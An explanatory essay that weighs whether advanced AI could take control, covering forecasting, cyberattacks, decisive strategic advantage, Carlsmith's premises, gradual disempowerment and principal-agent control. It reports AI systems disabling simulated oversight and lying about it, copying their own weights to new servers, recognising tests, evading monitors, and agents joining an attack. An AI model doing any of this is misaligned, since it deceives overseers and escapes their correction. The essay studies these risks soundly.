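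The engine's results also depended on its knowledge of its opponents. It was already far stronger than Navara when it lost to him, and it improved by learning which difficulties cause people to make mistakes. A much smarter system with little experience of fighting people might also do worse at first than its intelligence would suggest.

### Predicting events and persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess, where computers far outperform people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance and can't be eliminated, and that people already perform close to the best possible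 level.

A standard way to score forecasts shows what they mean. Each forecast's penalty is the square of the gap between the probability it gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still has an average penalty of 0.21, and someone who says 0.6 has 0.22. On 50 such questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about one time in five.

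But p depends on what a forecaster can find out. A coup that looks like chance to a newspaper reader may be close to certain to the officers planning it. An AI that read every local newspaper and shipping record might reduce errors that had seemed irreducible. If such information was available but nobody had time to read it, people would be further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

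An AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people also enter. The win shows that AI can finish ahead of a field of practised human forecasters, but it does not refute the prediction that AI would have no meaningful advantage over trained people, and in particular over teams. The winning margin may have been small, and luck plays a part in any single tournament. If AI systems kept winning by clear margins against well-equipped teams, the prediction would be wrong. Even then, the weather example suggests that they would not be able to forecast very far ahead.

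The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study of how well language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such tests are weak evidence of whether AI could talk people into something dangerous, since people often give to charity willingly. A direct test would require persuading people to do something that clearly harmed them, such as handing their savings to a stranger, and few ethics committees would allow it. The prediction is therefore hard to refute by experiment, though fraud shows that people can sometimes be persuaded to act against their interests.

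A machine that wanted power might get it without persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Politicians win votes and companies win customers mostly by convincing people that they will benefit. A system much better than people at this could gain a lot of influence, especially if it could talk to millions of people at once. It might gain less if rivals used equally persuasive AI, or if people became more suspicious of persuasion in general.

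### Attacks on computer networks

Computer security gives AI room to outperform people. Attackers compete against defenders, speed matters, and an attacker often learns within seconds whether something has worked. An attacker also needs only one way in. If each of a company's 300 computers has a 1% chance of an unrepaired fault, and the faults are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one computer is vulnerable.

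The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks how well advanced AI models can attack simulated networks without human help. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found faster progress than the earlier trend suggested.

Tests on simulated networks are good evidence that AI is quickly getting better at cyberattacks. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do against well-defended real networks, where staff may notice an intruder and disconnect machines. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Whichever side acts faster may benefit more from AI, and many hospitals and town councils take months to install fixes.

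Breaking into a computer is a more direct route to power than winning at chess, because computers hold money and secrets and run machinery. But whoever takes over a factory's computers controls only that factory, which can't run faster than its motors allow or make things it doesn't have the materials for.

### Experiments, factories and other people

Much of what people do is waiting for something physical to happen. Suppose a new medicine takes two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. To save more time, it would have to make the trials fewer or shorter. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she also describes how the world might look without it. In that scenario, AI brings a brief golden age of science. Progress is extremely fast only in fields where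 thinking was the main obstacle, and medicine is not one of them.

Cleverness can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, often gives within minutes an answer that used to take a laboratory months or years. It can do this because it learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had already worked out by experiment. No such collection exists for many other questions, including how a society would react to a new tax. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't let AI developers experiment on people and organisations as fast as they like, because mistakes would do too much harm. The need for experiments slows down AI research too, though AI researchers can run many of them on the same computers.

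Factories also take time to build. Ordinary concrete needs about a month to reach its intended strength. A new power station or chip plant takes years, and the machines inside it come from other factories that also have to be built and supplied with energy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the economic historian Paul David on how slowly American industry benefited from electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity gains were still hard to find. They came once owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

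A very intelligent adviser could have shortened that delay by describing the right layout at the start, but owners would still have needed money to rebuild and a reason to scrap factories that worked. The economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion notes a similar contrast in 2026, when AI was solving open problems in mathematics while American long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. Being better than people at the harder intellectual task did not quickly make AI successful at driving, partly because proofs are easier to check. Self-driving lorries may yet replace the drivers.

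The remaining obstacle is that most large projects need many people to cooperate. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its result, and he considers other people its greatest source. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health officials had extensive information and expertise but still could not get much of the public to wear masks. A better persuader might have succeeded, but the officials' failure suggests that knowing what people ought to do is little help in getting them to do it.

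Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, remarks that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin achieved his goals through millions of officials, soldiers and workers who obeyed him. A machine that depended on people would also need to persuade or force them to obey, and one that depended on robots would first need somebody to build them.

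Physical delays protect people much less against a machine that takes over existing factories and weapons than against one that has to build its own. An officer who stages a coup uses an army that already exists, but still needs the soldiers to follow orders.

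## Could a much smarter system seize control?

Ngo warns in *AGI safety from first principles* that greater ability would not by itself put AI in control. He doubts that one modern person sent back to the Stone Age could take over the world with only their far greater knowledge. The traveller would know about engines and antibiotics but would have no factory or followers, and might not know how to light a fire.

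Ngo describes two ways AI might take control. One system could seize power using technological breakthroughs it had made. Or several misaligned systems could gain influence until they were more powerful than people and aligned AI. He thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how people deploy them, and whether companies and governments can coordinate.

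In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview by Filan, Ngo said he expected a noticeable build-up to human-level AI, but perhaps a shorter one than governments would need. He pointed out that the world took decades to start taking global warming seriously. The build-up is now visible in the length of task that AI agents can complete, which has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. METR's figures from January 2026 show it doubling every 89 days since 2024, and the AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months on a stricter measure.

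People can see more of what AI systems are doing than they could in 2020, because the leading models now write out much of their reasoning before they answer. During safety tests, OpenAI's o3 wrote that its task might be a test. This visibility is useful, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Developers can also make the problem worse by penalising bad behaviour, since a model may learn to produce output that gets past the monitors.

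The harm a deployed system could do depends on what it can access, how important those things are, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to a cloud-computing account has many more opportunities to do harm than a customer-service chatbot. Companies have a reason to grant wide access, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves little work.

Coordination has made the least progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers from many countries agree should be studied, including methods for assessing the risk of losing control, but it does not oblige any company to slow down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends that governments prepare emergency plans, which would help only if people noticed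 the emergency in time.

### A decisive strategic advantage

To take over alone, a system would need what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. That actor could also be a government or company that owns a powerful AI. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible, and so overlook how much power even an obedient one would give its users.

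Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to withstand every later attack. A system could therefore do terrible damage without being able to take control.

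Bostrom thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. That depends on the pace of progress. If a leader and its closest rival both double their capability every D months, a lead of m months makes the leader

2^(m/D)

times as capable as the rival. With a doubling time of a year, a six-month lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, it makes the leader 64 times as capable. The leader would still have to turn its capability into power before the rival caught up. If that required a factory that took two years to build, a six-month lead would be gone before the factory opened.

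The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world and instead proposed international control of atomic energy. *Superintelligent takeover* says the plan failed because Stalin realised that America's allies could outvote his own. America's lead was also smaller than it sounds, because the country had few bombs at first and the Soviet army occupied much of Europe.

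Bostrom argues that much of what stops people from using such an advantage would not stop an AI. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than a second fortune would help. An AI whose aim made twice the resources exactly twice as good would take the bet at a 51% chance of winning, since its expected holdings would be 2 × 0.51, or 1.02 times what it started with. But the argument doesn't show that training would produce such an aim. A more cautious system might prefer a small, safe share of the world's resources to a gamble on all of them.

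### Carlsmith's six premises

AI systems could also take power together, without any one having a decisive lead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) allows for both possibilities. He considers systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how having power would affect those plans. These are the "strategic planners" in the table.

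Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table compares his original figures with the median answers given in May 2023 by a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planners are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
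| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

His figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Most of his doubt comes from the two premises that he puts at 40%: that safe systems are much harder to build, and that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power. If he were certain of either one, the total would be about 13%, and if he were certain of both, it would be 32%.

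Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Some of the premises look more likely now than in 2021, because companies already build and sell agents that plan. If we treat the first two rows of the table as certain and leave the rest unchanged, the overall estimate is about 10%.

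Other people's estimates differ enormously. In Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, twelve reviewers, including Kokotajlo, Thorstad and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, gave overall estimates ranging from a tiny fraction of 1% to well over half. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Their medians in the table multiply to only 0.2%, partly because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' overall estimates.

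The superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith did that people would build such systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they were far more confident that people would contain the damage, and put the chance of serious damage growing into a permanent loss of power at 5%. If Carlsmith adopted that figure and kept his other estimates, his total would fall to about 0.6%.

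A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Societies recover from disasters on that scale. Carlsmith expects that people would often respond to a serious failure by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties. After several nuclear accidents, for instance, some countries built far fewer nuclear power stations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses severity and persistence to distinguish bounded from strict loss of control.

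But unlike a hurricane, a power-seeking system might resist the people who clean up after it. Carlsmith also worries that AI could improve too quickly for people to learn from early failures, or that careful companies could lose business to careless ones. People might also decide that removing a system would be too disruptive, for example if they had to shut down the internet to do it. These are good reasons to think 5% is too low, but we can't tell from them by how much.

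Multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People hesitate to give any claim a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Soares objects that Carlsmith treats disaster as needing many steps, when a good outcome may need just as many things to go right.

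### If anyone builds it

The strongest case that a takeover would succeed is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They say nobody knows what aims those methods give an AI. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but the people it produced invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to differ from its training goals in equally strange ways.

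Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that almost any such aim would be better served by a world without people, who use up resources and might switch the AI off or build a rival. They don't claim to know how the AI would win. They compare the situation to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that you will lose even if you can't predict its moves.

Their most important point is that developers can't safely test whether an AI would take over. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the fault. But an AI too weak to take over can't show what it would do if it could. The first real test comes when it is strong enough, and if the developers have made a mistake by then, nobody will be left to correct it.

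Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk, replied that this argument relies on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to establish. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from each generation of systems and use it to help contain the next, slightly more capable one. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in thousands of chosen situations, reward the exact behaviour they want and examine its internal workings. He also argued that an AI whose aims are slightly wrong would not necessarily want to get rid of people.

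Gradual progress would help less if AI systems behaved well only while they were weak, because years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence about the first system able to seize control. Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives a good reason for alarm, but it does not justify near-certainty, which would require nearly every attempt to produce an AI with hostile aims and an overwhelming advantage. The comparison with chess assumes that advantage, but chess programs lose to people when they start with too few pieces.

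### Is an advanced society easier to take over?

In his conversation with Baumann, Gloor argues that a quick takeover becomes more likely as technology advances, because a smarter system has more tools it can use. He mentions a film in which a supercomputer controls all the street lights, which would be impossible in a city that had never connected them to computers. He thinks a superintelligence built 100 years from now might take over even more easily, unless people protected their tools from it.

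Vinding replies that a more advanced society also has more capable defenders. Their abilities would be closer to whatever limits exist, so a new system would have less of an advantage over them. The system would also have more technology to master, and people would know more about the risks and how to counter them.

But better tools for both sides don't guarantee a balance. Nielsen points out that a fairly simple weapon, such as a nuclear bomb, can be very hard to defend against. A society can also know a great deal about technology and still be wrong about what comes next. Nielsen describes how Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

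A December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid is a small test of both views. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. The attack was possible only because computers controlled the grid, which supports Gloor's view, but the damage was limited because the old switches still worked and people knew how to use them. An advanced society is therefore easier to take over if it discards its older methods as it adopts new ones, which is partly its choice.

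Baumann expects machines to surpass people in one field after another rather than in everything at once, with common sense and social skills among the harder ones. That would give defenders some warning. But he still thinks there is a decent probability that a smarter-than-human system would achieve dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it can't do itself.

### Would many AI systems act together?

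Even if one system couldn't take over alone, many might together. A company that builds a very capable system will probably run many copies of it. Ngo told Filan that many copies would not be much safer than one, because they would all have the same faults. Carlsmith thinks copies might coordinate much better than human groups, and that even AI systems with different aims might cooperate against people.

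Copies of an AI system that share a goal will not always cooperate. They can work together if the goal is to get a particular forest planted, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they may compete for the same computers, much as identical twins can quarrel over an inheritance. Companies also give copies different tasks and information, and could use some copies to monitor others.

A plot is usually harder to keep secret the more members it has, because any of them could reveal it. But if one copy of a model would keep the secret, the others probably would too, so monitors built from a different model give better protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little real-world evidence of such collusion. Since then, METR has reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

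### Could it manage without people?

AI systems would also have to keep their computers running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults interrupted training on 16,384 chips 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software restarted the training almost every time with little human help, but people still had to replace broken parts. Until machines can make such repairs and run the chip factories and power stations, a system that drove people away would soon stop running.

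This makes an early war against humanity a poor plan, but humans could still lose control early. Every dictator depends on farmers, soldiers and electricians, few of whom have any say in what he does. Carlsmith notes that an AI could get people to work for it through pay, promises, persuasion or threats. Many might not know or care that they were working for an AI. He also thinks its main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services.

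People's work gives them power over an AI only if they can act together to withhold it. Replacing one electrician who walks out is much easier than replacing striking workers at every power station. Countries would also struggle to act together, because any country that switched off its AI systems would lose their benefits while its rivals kept theirs.

### How likely do experts think it is?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability that people will lose control, because experts disagree too much. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the scenarios the report considers, regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. These scenarios require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way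 that gives them the opportunity.

The report gives a partial list of the capabilities that might matter. They are:

- carrying out long plans with many tools, despite obstacles
- deceiving people
- working out what people believe and intend
- recognising its own situation, including when it is being tested
- avoiding or disabling oversight
- persuading people to act or to change their minds
- copying or adapting itself

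Experts don't agree on which combination of abilities would be enough for a system to seize control, or how good it would have to be at each. It would also have to use several of these abilities together, over long periods and outside the laboratory, where people would be trying to stop it.

Laboratory tests have found early signs of some of these abilities. In one, models that had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. The test shows that they could do this, but it is weak evidence of what they would do unprompted, because the instruction practically invited it. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) to new servers. However, models still could not reliably complete all the steps needed to keep running independently.

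The February 2026 report concluded that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That evidence was already becoming outdated when the report came out. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. A takeover would probably require a system to succeed at much longer tasks while people tried to stop it.

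## Could control pass without anyone seizing it?

In 1863, Samuel Butler expected machines to become dominant without conquest. The modern version of this idea is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces their work and judgement step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system plotted against anyone.

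The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described something similar six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can easily count reported crimes, but not the crimes it prevented. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, and trial and error works best on measurable goals. Christiano therefore expects AI to get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, until the easiest way to improve the figures is to hide failures and discourage complaints. People would correct the measures for a while, but the job would eventually become too complicated for them. He thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer at first.

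Christiano's story depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong measure. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each system did exactly what its user asked.

### What being needed does for people

People influence large institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think they have even more influence simply because institutions need them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Companies supply coffee because people who want coffee earn money to buy it.

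AI could break this link. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator did the sums, but somebody still had to know which sums to do, and AI can increasingly do that too. Competition then pushes firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks. Suppose an AI system makes 50,000 purchasing decisions a day and a person can check 50. A firm that checks every decision needs 1,000 people, while a rival that checks one in a thousand needs only one.

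Wages might not give much warning. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while some tasks still need people, but collapse before machines can do every task. People could also lose influence while their incomes grew, if AI companies' spending grew much faster. In a worse case, those companies would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

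Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, their forces did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An automated army would hesitate only if somebody had designed it to. AI could also help a government detect protests before they grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need an AI to tell them what the law was.

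The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would weaken if machines wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people spread it because it amused them, so it is weak evidence that culture could do without a human audience.

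A government might not correct an unhealthy economy, and public opinion might not correct either one, because money can buy political influence and advertising. Tobacco companies bought both for decades. Firms that profit from replacing workers could likewise use those profits to oppose limits on replacing them. A government could tax the firms and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the government for their living just as it stopped relying on them for revenue.

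### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a government has revenue of 100, 60 of it from taxes on labour. A training scheme that costs 3 and raises wages by 10% brings in another 6, so it pays for itself. A strike that halves the revenue from labour for a year costs the government 30, so it saves money by making concessions that cost 15. If taxes on AI profits grow until labour provides only 10 of the 100, the same scheme brings in 1 and the same strike costs 5. The government now saves money by cutting the training and waiting for the strikers to give up.

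The result depends on why labour's share falls. If AI makes the government six times richer and wages stay the same, labour still provides 60, but out of 600. The training scheme still pays for itself and the strike still costs 30, but that is now only 5% of the budget. The government could easily afford either to hold out against strikers it disliked or to be generous, and its finances would no longer give it a strong reason to do one or the other.

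Some governments already depend mostly on money that their citizens did not earn, and political scientists call them rentier states. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) quotes a definition in which foreigners pay the money directly to the state and only a few people do the work that generates it. Most examples are oil producers. Scholars of the Middle East summed up the political effect as "no representation without taxation".

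Ross finds much evidence for such an effect. No country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960, and a statistical review of 29 studies found that oil harms democracy. The effect is clearest in countries that were already autocratic, where oil helps the regime survive. Ross finds less evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

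Others doubt that oil is to blame. Countries differ in many ways that could affect both their dependence on oil and their politics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argue that earlier studies covered too few years to separate these influences. According to Andersen and Ross, Haber and Menaldo used data for 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence of a curse. Ross thinks the effect appeared only after the 1970s, in which case a study of two centuries could easily miss it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil matters but think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenue helped them industrialise, and that Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the 20th century.

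The oil evidence therefore gives people in established democracies some reassurance, and people in autocracies much less. But it may not carry over to AI. Oil replaces tax revenue, but the government still needs soldiers, clerks and teachers. AI could replace many of them too, which would weaken citizens' position far more than oil does. Oil money also often goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits would go first to companies, and a government that relied on taxes from five companies would have to accommodate them. On the other hand, the Arabian monarchies had few state institutions before the mid-20th century. A country with long-established courts, parties and unions might defend its citizens better. Researchers also disagree about how oil protects autocrats. If it does so by paying for police and favours, the loss of taxes on labour may matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

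### Owners, voters and honest advisers

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and could still vote. Retired people pay little tax on wages and could hardly stop the economy by striking, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because retirees vote in large numbers.

Owning things has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. Suppose a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After ten years the family is 63% richer, but its share of all wealth has fallen by about three-quarters. A family that owned part of every company would keep up if the fastest-growing companies sold shares to the public.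 But many people own almost nothing and would depend on what the government gave them.

Owners also have to know what their property is doing. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. He also imagines a general who gives an order to an automated army, and nothing happens. In both cases, people keep their legal rights but can no longer exercise them.

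Votes have a similar weakness. Pensioners' votes count because officials carry out the results and soldiers would probably not help a government that cancelled an election. If machines did both jobs, the vote would be only as secure as the machines' instructions. This gives countries a reason to keep people in courts, election offices and armies even where machines would be cheaper.

A well-behaved AI could help by warning people that they were losing influence and advising them how to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with automated negotiations. But a warning is not enough when each firm gains by replacing its staff whatever the others do. An honest AI adviser might have to tell a manager that automation was bad for society and that the firm would go bankrupt without it. Advice would help more if AI could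 also arrange agreements and check that everyone kept them, because firms and countries could then hold back without falling behind their rivals.

### Would people put up with it?

In both accounts, reformers lose to competition and to the systems they are trying to change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their say usually react. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did.

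Jedlička also thinks the reaction could come before the technology. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money at once. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their jobs might revolt, or elect a government that banned it, before AI could do those jobs. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity. He expects the outcome to differ between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent.

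This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without a struggle, but they could still lose. The machine-breakers did not stop the factories. People whose living depended on AI companies might also side with the companies, as Jedlička himself suggests. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' labour, so people would have the best chance of changing course early on, when the danger was still hard to see and many were still benefiting.

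Estimates of the danger are little more than guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Jedlička considers the gradual scenarios unlikely to unfold as described, but gives no figure.

### A few people in command

Control could also pass from most people to a few whose obedient AI systems serve them like the added limbs in Butler's second letter. Most humans would then lose control to other humans rather than to another species.

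AI could make an illegal seizure of power easier to keep secret, because fewer people would have to know about it. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of exposing the plan. A plan that needs 100 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 77% chance. AI systems that did the work of the other 95 people would remove most of the risk of exposure, unless their developers had trained them to refuse such orders.

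A small group might gain control without breaking the law. A company whose AI did the work of millions of people could become richer than most governments and pay for election campaigns. It could also keep its best models private, leaving its rivals and regulators with worse advice. Obedience alone therefore doesn't make AI safe for most people, because safety also depends on whom the systems obey and whether they would help that person break the law.

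The few might not stay in charge for long. If they relied on AI for information, strategy and protection, they could end up like Christiano's investors. They would also have fewer people around them to notice that something was wrong.

### How much have people already handed over?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay in charge because automated systems make mistakes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe a list they compiled of about 50 ways organisations use software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these uses still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. Regulators can also add safeguards after a failure. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and regulators responded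 with new curbs, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

The AI Futures Project replies that this argument is based on the most careful users, while the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public. The company took it down briefly, and the AI Futures Project says that millions of people kept asking it to settle questions of fact after it came back. The group also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. Many of these people started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to approve a system.

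But people can use AI often without letting it decide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are two years old and probably too low now. Hours are also a poor measure of influence, since a minister could settle a policy by asking AI one question. In April 2025, reporters suggested that American officials had done something like this with import tariffs, because four popular chatbots, when asked, proposed much the same formula as the officials had used. The government denied it, and the match is weak evidence because an official could have thought of such a simple formula without help.

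Surveys of use also can't distinguish people who take advice from people who hand over the decision. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and one who copies out whatever it prescribes both count as users. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision comes closer to measuring delegated decisions. But a company that builds AI is unusually skilled at using it and has unusual reasons to trust it.

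Employers could measure how much their staff delegate to an AI system by secretly adding bad recommendations and counting how many are caught. Suppose a bank's staff approve 98% of an AI system's loan recommendations. The system might nearly always be right, or the staff might have stopped checking. If the bank added 100 bad recommendations and the staff caught 90, they would clearly still be exercising judgement. If they caught only five, the system would in effect be making the decisions, even though a person signed every loan.

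## Can a less capable party keep control of a more capable one?

People often control others who are more capable than they are. A hospital board can discipline or dismiss a surgeon, even though its members could not do the surgeon's job. So a machine's greater ability would not automatically put it in charge. But this kind of control depends on conditions, some of which would disappear if the gap in ability were very large.

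### Employers, bands, voters and babies

Economists call the employer in such a case the principal and the expert the agent. They study what happens when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. For example, a manager hires a salesman, for whom working hard is as unpleasant as losing £10. Hard work raises his chance of making a sale from 50% to 80%. If the manager could watch him, she could pay £10 for hard work and nothing for idling. If she can see only whether he made the sale, and can't fine him for failing, she has to offer a bonus b large enough to make hard work worth his while:

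0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b.

The bonus must be at least £33.33, so the salesman receives £26.67 on average for effort that costs him £10. Economists call the extra £16.67 an agency rent. If hard work raised the chance of a sale only to 60%, the bonus would have to be £100 and the rent would be £50. Control therefore gets more expensive as the agent's work gets harder to judge from the results.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fears about AI do not fit what economists know about agency failures. Employers lose something to their experts, but rarely everything. This is only partly reassuring, because economists have hardly studied principals who reason much worse than their agents. They usually assume in their models that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. A manager who has never heard of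 a particular kind of fraud can't write a contract against it. Ordinary rents, the gains agents make at their principals' expense, would also be enough for Christiano's scenario if AI systems kept them and used them to acquire influence.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares getting AI to do what people want with writing contracts, which never cover every case. A farmer who agrees to deliver a tonne of peas knows that the buyer does not want rotten ones, even if the contract doesn't mention it, and a judge would know it too. People can fill such gaps because they have similar minds. Language models have learned a lot about what people want from human writing, so AI might still be able to fill some of these gaps even if it were much more capable than people. But an agent that knows what the buyer wants can still deliver rotten peas if nobody will check.

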